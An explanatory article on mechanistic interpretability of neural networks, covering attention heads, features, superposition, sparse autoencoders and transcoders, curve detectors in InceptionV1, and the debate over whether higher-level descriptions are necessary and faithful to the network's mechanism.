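# Attention heads, features and other higher-level descriptions of neural networks, and whether they are faithful

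## What a transformer computes, and the descriptions people put on it

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic on lists of numbers. Engineers choose the structure of the chain, and training then adjusts the *weights*, the numbers the network multiplies incoming numbers by, until the outputs are good. For each input, the network also produces intermediate results called *activations*. Anyone with a language model's weights can compute every activation exactly. But when researchers explain a model to each other, they say things like "this attention head copies names" or "that neuron detects curves." Researchers disagree about how much they need these higher-level descriptions, and about what must be true of the network for one to be correct.

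### The residual stream

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each one. From then on it keeps one running vector per token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the *residual stream*. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. If x is the vector at one position, a layer does this:

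```
x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads)
x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)
```

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities for the next token.

Because each layer only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth is exactly the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier components contributed. A component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes" to the stream when it adds a vector. Whatever one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it, so a component in layer 30 can read directly what one in layer 2 wrote. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would leave the outputs unchanged, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate, such as coordinate 17, to mean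 anything by itself.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list, typically four times as long, and passes each entry through a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. A second matrix brings the result back to the width of the stream. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's *neurons*. Since the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, it makes sense to ask what an individual neuron stands for. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes MLP layers as processing information within a position and attention layers as moving it between positions.

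### One attention head on three tokens

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. Each has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and at position i it computes:

```
score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)      for each position j up to i
A(i, j)     = exp(score(i, j)) / (sum of exp(score(i, k)) over all k up to i)
output(i)   = W_O × (sum over j of A(i, j) × W_V x_j)
```

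The vector W_Q x_i is the *query*, W_K x_j the *key* and W_V x_j the *value*. The middle line, the softmax, turns scores into positive numbers that add up to one. These numbers are the *attention pattern*, and a head "attends" to position j to the degree A(i, j). (Real implementations also divide the scores by a constant, which one can absorb into W_Q.)

After the text "Ann phoned because", a likely next word is "she". Suppose the stream has only four coordinates and, unlike in a real network, each has a plain meaning. The first is 1 for a name. The second is the name's gender, +1 for feminine and −1 for masculine. The third is 1 for a word that opens a clause. The fourth starts at 0, and the final matrix turns a positive number there into a higher score for "she" and a negative number into a higher score for "he". The head's queries, keys and values are single numbers. The query is twice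 the third coordinate, the key is the first coordinate, and the value is the second. W_O writes the head's result into the fourth coordinate. At "because", the query is 2.

| Token | Stream vector | Key | Score from "because" | Attention | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.79 | 1 |
| phoned | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| because | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |

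The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 1 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives the attention column. The weighted sum of the values is 0.79, so the head adds (0, 0, 0, 0.79) to the stream at "because". The stream there becomes (0, 0, 1, 0.79), which increases the support for "she".

Replacing "Ann" with "Bob", whose vector is (1, −1, 0, 0), leaves the keys, the scores and the attention pattern unchanged, but the output becomes −0.79, which favours "he". Elhage and colleagues build their account of heads on this separation. The product of W_Q (transposed) and W_K, called the *QK circuit*, sets where the head attends, and the product W_O W_V, called the *OV circuit*, sets what the head moves from there. In the example, each product is a four-by-four matrix with a single nonzero entry. Real heads are much less tidy, but Elhage and colleagues report heads in somewhat larger models that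 carry a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words.

A picture of an attention pattern shows only the QK half of a head. Reversing the sign of W_O in the example would leave the picture unchanged, but the head would push towards the wrong pronoun. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from many laboratories, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn that attention patterns can often mislead. Researchers have come to rely on changing what a head does and observing the result. Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace the history of this shift in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Researchers still inspect heads visually as well. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present an interactive tool for inspecting single heads in large models.

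### A complete description that explains little

Elhage and colleagues completed the analysis for a very small kind of transformer, with a single layer of attention heads and no MLP. Multiplying each head's OV circuit by the starting vectors on one side and the final matrix on the other gives a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The table shows how much attending to token a raises the score of token c. The QK circuit gives a similar table of how strongly token b attends to token a. Together, the two tables give rules of the form "a, then later b, so c is more likely next".

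Some of these rules explain errors that would be baffling to someone who saw only the model's outputs. If a head uses an earlier "keep" to promote both "in mind" and "at bay", it must also promote "in bay" and "at mind", because one table scores "keep" with "in", another scores "keep" with "mind", and neither scores all three words together.

The tables fully describe how the head works, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV table has some 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database, where the algorithm is clear but there is far too much for anyone to hold in mind. They also summarize some heads as "copying heads", which make a token more likely after attending to it. By a measure based on the eigenvalues of the OV tables, 10 of the 12 heads in one such model are copying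 heads, though this higher-level description is slightly wrong in places. They note that the measure is imperfect, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some of the tokens it supposedly copies.

Deeper networks cannot be reduced even to the tables, because heads in a second layer act on what the first layer wrote, and MLPs add nonlinear steps in between. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, depend on reading the output of an earlier layer. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled computer program, which is finite and complete but has no variable names. Just as y = x + 5 is no use to a reader who does not know what x and y hold, a weight is meaningful only to someone who knows what the activations it connects represent. The reverse engineer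 therefore has to divide the activations into parts that make sense separately, and it is not obvious how to divide them.

### Features, superposition and circuits

Researchers usually call such a part a *feature*, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, typically as a direction in the space of activations. The dot product of the activation vector with that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. A *feature detector* is a neuron or direction that researchers describe as responding to one such property.

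Olah objects that defining a feature as "a property people can articulate" arbitrarily excludes any feature that people do not understand. But if any function of the input can count as a feature, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes, though he admits that this definition is fuzzier. He also mentions a proposal to count as a feature anything that would get its own neuron in a network with enough neurons.

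Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they stand for more than one feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The neuron is in InceptionV1, an older image classifier built from convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every place in the picture. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Attention heads can be polysemantic too.

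A leading explanation is *superposition*, the representation of more features than there are dimensions or components. Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. When only the second feature is active, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the feature is recovered perfectly. When the first and second are both active at strength 1, their readings fall to 0.5 each. The arrangement causes little error as long as the features seldom occur together. The error is even smaller in high-dimensional spaces, which have room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles.

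Olah and colleagues found what looks like a case of superposition in InceptionV1. One layer contains a clean car detector, a neuron that responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Later layers can still tell cars from dogs because the two rarely appear together. Superposition remains a hypothesis about why neurons are polysemantic. A network with only a few features might also have polysemantic neurons if it stores those features along directions that do not line up with its neurons.

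A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components, with the connections among them, that researchers think is responsible for a particular behaviour. The components can be neurons, heads or features, so researchers must choose which kinds to use before they can propose a circuit.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features outnumber neurons, one can try to recover them by training a second network on the activations of the first. A *sparse autoencoder* takes an activation vector a and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

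```
z    = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)       how active each dictionary feature is
â    = W_dec z + b_dec             the rebuilt activation
loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ ‖z‖₁           reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty
```

The penalty ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations, and λ sets its weight in the loss. The three arrows from before show why the loss needs it. The vector (−0.5, 0.87) is the second arrow, so z = (0, 1, 0) rebuilds it exactly. Because the three arrows sum to zero, z = (1, 2, 1) also rebuilds it exactly. Both answers have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is 1 for the first and 4 for the second, so the first has the lower loss. Researchers report sparsity as *L0*, the average number of active features, here per token. The first answer has one active feature and the second has three.

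A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the network, but not how a layer turns the features before it into the features after it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP and another feature after it. An experiment on one sentence may show that the surname feature helped activate the later one, but not whether English surnames would have done so too, or whether Polish surnames always do.

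Their remedy, the *transcoder*, reads the MLP's input x and is trained to match the MLP's output, so the error term becomes ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖², where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. The influence of an earlier feature on a later one is then the product of the earlier feature's activation on the given input and a number that depends only on the weights, so is the same for all inputs. Transcoders can have very many features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features each on the Qwen-3 language models. When researchers substitute transcoders for parts of a network and study the result in place of the original, they call it a *replacement model*. Dunefsky and colleagues call their error term "faithfulness loss", but it measures only how closely the outputs agree. *Mechanistic faithfulness* also requires agreement with the steps by which the network computes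 its output.

### Removing a component, or swapping its value

*Ablation* means removing a component, or replacing its output with an uninformative value, and seeing what changes. Setting the output of the pronoun head to zero on "Ann phoned because" leaves the fourth coordinate empty and removes the preference for "she". This shows that the head mattered, but not what it contributed.

An *interchange intervention*, or activation patching, replaces an internal value with the one it takes on another input. For example, we can run the network on "Bob phoned because", save the head's output of −0.79, and insert it into the run on "Ann phoned because". The prediction then changes to "he". Since the two texts differ only in the name, the head's output must carry information that distinguishes the names and affects the predicted pronoun.

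The choice of the second input limits what the test can reveal. Sharkey and colleagues describe patching activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the patched components affect which capital the model names. The swap cannot detect the components that make the model name a city at all, because they do the same thing in both runs. If the test instead substitutes an artificial value, such as zero, the component may never take that value in normal use, and the network's reaction may then be poor evidence about its ordinary behaviour.

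### Three claims in one label

A label such as "curve detector" can be a claim about a neuron's activity (it is active when a curve is present), its effect (it changes the output because of the curve) or the steps it carries out (it computes the presence of a curve in a particular way). The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are ten neurons in an early layer, each tuned to curves of a different orientation. They are useful for distinguishing these claims because few units have been studied more closely.

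*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) mostly tested neuron activity. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The groups matched different levels of firing in one chosen neuron. Many of the patches that excited it most were clocks, so a researcher who looked only at the top examples could have called it a clock detector. Drawn curves with no clock around them ruled that out by driving the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average. There is better evidence that a curve is present when the neuron fires strongly than that the neuron fires whenever a curve is present. It seldom fires strongly, and most of the patches that count as curves appear to be ones where it fires faintly or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this at least partly to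 labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves.

The list of curve detectors also depends on the unit of analysis. The ten neurons leave gaps in the range of orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers and found more curve detectors in those gaps.

As evidence that curve detectors affect later computation, Olah and colleagues point to the later neurons that take input from them. These neurons respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and the weights connect them to the curve detectors in the expected way. That does not establish whether a classification depends on the curve detectors' signal. Ablating a curve detector and measuring the change in the image class scores would test this. Even a large drop, however, would not prove that the curve itself mattered, because curve detectors also respond to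 short lines at right angles to the curve. One hypothesis Cammarata and colleagues mention is that this helps the network detect fur. If so, ablation could lower the score for a terrier for reasons that have little to do with curves. An interchange intervention between two images with different curves but the same fur would be a better test.

Olah and colleagues based the claim about steps on a procedure they inferred from the weights. Each curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors one layer earlier, through a five-by-five grid of weights. Where the orientations agree, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the neuron adds up evidence for short tangent pieces along the arc. Earlier detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then built a network by hand from the core ideas of this procedure. Its artificial neurons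 fire approximately as the trained ones do across a range of radii and orientations.

The procedure is therefore enough to detect curves, at least drawn ones. It is harder to say whether the trained network uses only this procedure, because Olah and colleagues also report many smaller weights whose role they do not understand, and two networks can agree on every test curve while computing the answer differently. Testing this requires changing the trained network's intermediate values and checking whether it responds as the proposed procedure predicts. The theory of causal abstraction defines this requirement precisely.

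## The case that higher-level concepts are necessary

Whether a higher-level description matches the network's steps matters only if people need such a description. On one view of interpretability they do, because people can understand a large network only through concepts at a higher level than its weights and activations. On this view, someone could compute every activation and still not understand the network, and more access of this kind would not help.

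### Full access to the parts

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) begins by imagining neuroscientists who can record a brain's activity in any detail they like while its owner performs a task, and can alter that activity with perfect precision. The paper cites many philosophers and cognitive scientists who hold that good explanations of thought and behaviour would still be far off. Real neuroscientists don't have this kind of access to brains, but researchers who study artificial neural networks already have it, limited only by the computation required.

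A small network from the same paper makes the gap visible. It has four inputs that are each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of four neurons, and one output. That makes thirteen variables, with 36 weights between them. The first hidden layer computes:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)      h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)      h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
```

When x1 and x2 are equal, h1 and h2 are both zero, and when they differ, exactly one of h1 and h2 is positive. The same holds for h3 and h4 with x3 and x4. For the inputs (1, 1, 0, 1), the layer's values are (0, 0, 0, 1), which show that the first two inputs match and the last two do not. The whole network distinguishes inputs where both pairs match or both differ from inputs, like these, where only one pair matches. Someone could compute every output correctly from the 36 weights without noticing this rule.

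Geiger and colleagues hold that explaining an outcome means identifying what made a difference to it and answering questions about what would have happened otherwise. The rule makes this easy, since we can see from it, without any arithmetic, that flipping x1 and x2 together will never change the answer. But nothing in the rule corresponds to the second hidden layer.

The usual vocabulary for such cases comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information in *Vision* (1982). The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. A cash register, for example, adds prices, may do so digit by digit with carrying, and may use gears or transistors. A complete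 account of the gears need not mention addition, and it would not apply to a register with transistors. For the curve detectors of InceptionV1, the problem is to find which way a boundary bends, the algorithm adds up evidence from short tangent pieces, and the implementation consists of grids of weights. One can also divide the levels more finely. Geiger and colleagues point out that "stochastic gradient descent" names a general procedure for training networks, "Adam" names a more specific version of it, and a particular program must also specify details such as the learning rate.

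In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used the methods of neuroscience to study a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles. The chip ran three video games, which stood in for behaviours, and they could record the state of every transistor. When they removed transistors one at a time, some removals stopped one game and left the others running. Those transistors carry out parts of simple operations, such as addition, which the games rely on in different ways. The reasoning used in many studies of brain damage would mislabel some of them as "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording also found patterns with other standard methods, such as looking for transistors whose activity tracks the brightness of the screen, but these did not lead them to the concepts that engineers use to explain the chip.

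Jonas and Kording's study is good evidence that complete data and removal experiments are not enough to find the right concepts. It also gives a reason to doubt that any higher-level concept is better than none, because "Donkey Kong transistor" is one. Jonas and Kording could tell that this concept was wrong because the chip's designers had built the chip in levels and knew what those levels were. Nobody designed the intermediate levels of a trained network, and it may not have any that are equally clean.

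### Too many cases to go through

Four inputs of 0 or 1 give only sixteen cases, and a table of them would serve almost as well as the rule, but thirty such inputs give more than a billion. Olah argues that variables are needed because the volume of the input space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody can understand a large network by surveying what it does across its inputs. Restricting the survey to realistic inputs, an approach Olah once favoured, does not help enough. He notes that an arbitrary object could enter almost any photograph from any side, so even realistic images vary in a great many ways.

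Researchers can avoid the problem of having too many possible inputs by studying toy networks with few inputs, or by studying a network's behaviour close to one input, as they do with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to an output. Neither approach gives a general account of a large network. People who reverse engineer ordinary software face an equally large space of inputs and often succeed, because the code specifies what the program does for every input. A network's weights also determine its output for every input, but only someone who knows what the activations mean can interpret the weights, and the space of activations also has far too many dimensions to survey.

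Programmers get past this second obstacle because a program's memory is divided into variables that they can think about separately. Suppose a layer records twenty properties of an image, each present or absent. These can combine in over a million ways, but a reader who can understand each property separately has only twenty meanings to learn. Olah concludes that activations must also be divided into parts that can be understood separately. Some researchers would rather look for modules, which are large parts of the network that work fairly independently. Olah agrees that modules help but considers variables more basic, and finds the idea of a program with no coherent variables in its memory more "terrifying" than a program that is hard to understand because it is written as one giant function.

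Olah allows for exceptions. In transformers with attention heads and no MLPs, one can describe every operation in terms of the model's inputs and outputs, without intermediate variables. The one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed is an example, and its complete description has billions of table entries. Higher-level concepts are therefore not always necessary for a correct and complete description, but people need them to make sense of it.

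People can understand a large network only if they can divide its activations into meaningful parts, but that doesn't mean the network has such parts. Olah suggests it might, because the nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately. This makes training somewhat more likely to align features with neurons, much as processor instructions that work on whole bytes encourage programmers to keep one thing in each byte. But the alignment often fails, leaving polysemantic neurons that respond to several unrelated features.

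### Useful falsehoods

Any description of a large network that is short enough to grasp will omit most of what the network does and will be partly false. But scientists often use false assumptions to explain things. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, yet it explains why the pressure in a sealed container rises with temperature. A list of every molecule's position and velocity would be more accurate but explain less. The philosopher Will Fleisher applied this idea to AI in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Critics had objected that a simplified model of an opaque system offers only a rationalisation, because the model works completely differently from the system. Fleisher replied that researchers should treat such models as idealised scientific models, which can give genuine understanding of their targets even though they misrepresent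 them.

The comparison with physics only partly supports the case for higher-level concepts. Physicists can ignore the size of molecules because they know that it makes little difference at ordinary pressures, and roughly when it starts to matter. Someone who calls an attention head a "copying head" needs similar knowledge of when the head does something else, in order to tell whether the label is an idealisation or a mistake.

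Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, gives a different reason for working at a higher level. The concepts in a layer compete for limited room. Räz calls the whole set of them the layer's conceptual space, and argues that understanding this space may be necessary for understanding how the network forms any single concept. Räz illustrates this with a study by Zaslavsky and colleagues, who compared how speakers of different languages divide a standard palette of colours into named regions. The regions were close to those a mathematical theory predicts for a vocabulary that balances accuracy against compression. The whole division changes with the number of colour words, so the meaning of each word depends on which others the language has.

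If networks behave similarly, a researcher who studies one feature alone could misjudge it, because its boundaries depend on what else the layer has to represent. Räz qualifies the analogy, since colour words exclude one another and form no hierarchy, whereas a network that recognises animals may build "head" out of "eye" and "ear". Researchers also dispute whether the trade-off between accuracy and compression describes how networks learn. Räz thinks present methods for detecting concepts are unreliable, because they rely on examples and any set of examples fits several concepts. For example, a network that seems to detect aeroplanes may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

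### Starting from the top

Olah and Räz both look for concepts inside layers. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think even layers are too low a level to start from. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that large models are complex systems, whose countless weak, nonlinear connections produce behaviour that no component shows by itself. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. People often cannot explain their own choices either. Many small influences that no one could list may lead a driver to pick one parking space over the next. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to assume a model's reasoning follows steps a person could grasp.

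They also point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and suggest that if a paragraph could explain the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model to do the same job. But an explanation does not have to do the job of the thing it explains. A paragraph can explain how a dictionary is organised without containing the definitions. Their more serious argument is that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule gets right. A short description leaves out those cases, which are often the ones where a system becomes dangerous.

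Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering as an alternative. Its basic unit is a pattern of activity across many neurons. Researchers find the pattern associated with a property such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress it. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using the technique to make models more honest and harder to attack, and to make them unlearn dangerous knowledge. They also note that models often keep most of their behaviour after losing entire layers, and infer that how the parts are organised matters more than the parts themselves.

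Neither point shows which level is right. A model may still work after losing a layer because other layers compensate. An aircraft can also fly with one engine out, and its engines are still worth studying. And if a pattern across many neurons is a direction in activation space, it is a feature in the sense that Olah and colleagues use. In that case, the two camps disagree less about the unit of study than about whether one must also work out how the weights compute it. The point about exceptions applies to both camps, since "this pattern represents honesty" is also a short description.

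In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues for a still higher level of description. He says that we mainly explain people by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler, and that explanations of AI systems will probably need the same form. He sets researchers the goal of "thought logging", a running record of the relevant beliefs, desires and other attitudes in a system. A list of active features would not provide this record, because a feature for heat might be active when a model judges that it is hot outside, when it denies this, or when it writes a story about someone who hopes for a warm day. If we want to know what a model takes to be true and what it is trying to do, concepts such as "heat" are too low-level.

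Some alignment researchers suspect that in large networks, the highest-level description that is still reasonably tight consists of directions in activation space and simple functions of those directions. They think any higher-level description would be extremely leaky, meaning that its users would keep running into behaviour that depends on details it omits. They also think it is very hard to understand a network from directions alone, so they are pessimistic about understanding large networks.

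Others answer that we already rely on leaky abstractions. We predict people, animals, companies and markets fairly well, and can sometimes change what they do, without anything like an exact theory of them. The two sides partly disagree about standards. The doubters have in mind a guide that would accurately predict all of a system's behaviour, and they readily agree that no such guide exists for people or companies either. Their opponents would accept less accuracy in return for better predictions about situations no one has yet observed, especially about which ones could lead to danger. They add that even a description in terms of directions is inexact, since it probably ignores rounding errors, and that a version a person could follow would need much rougher approximations.

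The answer shows that an abstraction can fail in some cases and still be useful, but not that the abstractions available for a language model are as good as those we have for people. We have used "belief" and "desire" to explain one another for a very long time, and we know a good deal about when they fail. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about exceptions also challenges the hope of predicting behaviour in unfamiliar situations, because a description that compresses ordinary behaviour may be least accurate there. How well a given abstraction predicts new cases has to be tested on each network.

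### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

Every method of detecting concepts has weaknesses, so Räz recommends checking whether methods with different weaknesses agree. Curve detectors are among the concepts most thoroughly checked this way. Olah and colleagues list seven lines of evidence for them, which they intend as a general toolkit. Three concern the circuit: the weights that build the detectors, the later neurons that use them, and a network that researchers wrote by hand to imitate them. The other four concern what makes the neurons fire.

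One of these is feature visualization, in which a program adjusts the pixels of an image until a chosen neuron fires as strongly as possible. For the curve detectors, the result is always a curve, even when the program also rewards variety among the images. Olah and colleagues count this as causal evidence, since everything in the image is there because it made the neuron fire more. This result makes it unlikely that the neuron responds about equally to curves and to something unrelated. But the method shows only what makes the neuron fire most, and provides little evidence about weaker responses.

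Photographs fill some of that gap. The neuron that *Curve Detectors* examines most closely fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. To judge how much the weak responses matter, Cammarata and colleagues weighted each level of firing by its strength and frequency, which gives a rough estimate of how much each kind of image contributes to the neuron's output. Clear and imperfect curves account for 55% of that output by this estimate.

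Cammarata and colleagues attribute the remaining 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that cause the neuron to misfire. Cammarata, who labelled the images, began to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, and could no longer tell faint curves from imaginary ones. The researchers then visualized which signals from the previous layer had driven the neuron, and found subtle curves in many of the images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. Their explanation may be right, but this evidence is weaker than the original blind sorting, because someone who inspects a visualization already knows what the neuron is supposed to detect.

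Drawings allow more control. Cammarata and colleagues drew angles and rounded them step by step into arcs, and the neurons fired more strongly as the shapes became rounder. A sharp angle still produced some response if one of its sides lay along the tangent of the neuron's preferred curve. We would expect this of a neuron that adds up evidence from tangents, so the higher-level description also explains this exception. Changes in colour and brightness made little difference.

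The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or curvature could shift a neuron's response by several standard deviations, which the label "curve detector" would not suggest. Cammarata and colleagues conclude that the detectors are fragile, and suspect that changes to individual pixels could exploit them even more effectively.

In the remaining test, the researchers rotated photographs that excited one of the neurons. As each photograph turned, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started. This supports the claim that the neurons form a family, with each one detecting the same shape in a different orientation.

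The hand-written network was a harder test of the description, because Olah had to build the network from it. For *Curve Circuits*, Olah wrote a small program that set the weights without consulting the trained ones. Edge filters combine into rudimentary lines, which combine into full lines and early curves, and these combine into the final curve detectors. At each stage, a neuron gives positive weight to simpler shapes that lie along the tangent of its own shape. The network has hundreds of neurons in five layers and about 50,000 parameters.

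Nobody can hold 50,000 weights in mind, but Olah could write them without copying them from the trained network because a few concepts generate nearly all of them. The most important of these concepts is orientation. Many of the neurons are rotated copies of one another, so someone who understands one copy understands the rest, which reduces the amount to learn by a factor of about 50. Olah's reconstruction is the best evidence for the necessity view in the work on InceptionV1, since it is hard to see how anyone could have produced the weights from scratch without concepts such as "tangent" and "orientation".

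Colour and texture disrupt the hand-written detectors, while the trained ones tolerate them, so the plan behind the hand-written detectors omits whatever part of the trained circuit provides that tolerance. The hand-written detectors agree with the trained neurons on drawn curves, but this doesn't show how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs if they replaced its own neurons.

Olah and colleagues found neurons that no one had predicted, which they call high-low frequency detectors. These neurons respond when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other has only coarse, smooth variation. They puzzled the researchers at first, but they make sense as a way to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. This example counters the suspicion that researchers find curves because they went looking for curves, since it shows that the same methods can lead people to a concept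 they did not start with. Methods that match neurons against a fixed list of labels can only find concepts already on the list.

The objection that this work takes too long is harder to answer. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months, on ten neurons in an old and fairly small network. They say that they understood the basics at first glance and spent the months on details. That weakens the objection somewhat, although someone who glanced only at the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly could have mistaken it for a clock detector.

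The right concept can also change from one layer to the next. In the layer after the main curve detectors, one neuron looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, except that it also responds at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side and above. The two other angles are no longer exceptions if the neuron is described as a detector of tilted circles. Cammarata and colleagues give this neuron as an example of how subjective interpretation can be, since it sits where the network moves from abstract shapes to physical objects.

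Researchers have described even the curve family in more than one way. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the gaps between the ten neurons partly to "double curve" neurons, which respond to two orientations and help cover the missing ones. Gorton filled several of these gaps with autoencoder features, but *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that these features still divide the family into slices, each covering a narrow range of angles. Its method learns blocks of directions instead of single directions, and one block covers every orientation as a connected whole. On this description, InceptionV1 represents curve orientation as one continuous quantity, and the neurons and autoencoder features are both samples of it.

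The newer description also explains the old puzzle of why some families of curve neurons respond similarly to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees. Within the block, *Structuring Sparsity* finds components that repeat at different rates as the curve rotates, like cos θ, cos 2θ and cos 3θ. The cos 2θ component has the same value at θ and θ + 180°, and *Structuring Sparsity* concludes that these families read from it. A person can understand any of the three descriptions, whether it uses ten neurons, a larger set of slices or a single variable. The need for higher-level concepts therefore doesn't help us choose between them, and the choice has to depend on how the network uses orientation.

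## The case that a description must match the mechanism

A description can be easy to understand and even predict a network's outputs without being true of the network. On a second view of interpretability, nobody should believe such a description until it has been tested against the network's internals. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, warn against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's inner workings. They discuss LIME, a popular method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simpler model to the original model's outputs on similar inputs. LIME gives the same explanation for two networks that behave alike, however different they are inside. Its proponents count this as an advantage, but it means LIME cannot help determine which procedure a network follows.

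Two programs can sort the same list by different steps. One may swap neighbouring entries until the whole list is in order, while the other sorts each half and merges them. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses this comparison to explain a worry about transcoders. Olah is not very worried about sparse autoencoders, because they only describe what the activations contain. If the features make sense and rebuild the activations, the worst outcome is that the computation is hard to follow in terms of those features. But a transcoder can have intelligible features and closely match a layer's outputs on ordinary text while computing them by different steps from the layer's, and those steps may give different results on unusual text.

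Each transcoder has to reproduce the output of a single layer, which limits how far its steps can differ from the layer's own, but Olah built a small example in which they do differ. He distinguishes this problem, which could prevent people from getting explanations they can trust, from needless complexity, which makes a network harder to understand. Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to treat it like remarks at a lab meeting. It does not measure how common the problem is in large models.

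### Four conditions on an explanation

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the field so that its explanations must match the mechanism. They count an explanation as mechanistic only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation is about the network itself, not the chatbot or other system that contains it, so reading the reasoning that a chatbot writes out does not qualify. An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network, not to fictions that help people make predictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation traces every causal step from input to output. Saying that the heart exists to pump blood, for example, gives its purpose but does not explain how it works. A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that a test could contradict.

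The label "this head copies names" meets these conditions only in part. It describes a real component of the network, but it leaves out how the head finds the name and how later layers use the head's output. Nobody can refute the label until its author says which texts the head should copy names in.

The ontic condition conflicts with Fleisher's defence of simplified models that misrepresent their targets, but the conflict is smaller than it looks because Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and accept that the right degree depends on the purpose. Someone who must guarantee the safety of a critical system needs a more precise explanation than someone who only wants to steer it. They also accept that every explanation contains some theory. For example, a researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions and that few of them are active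 at once.

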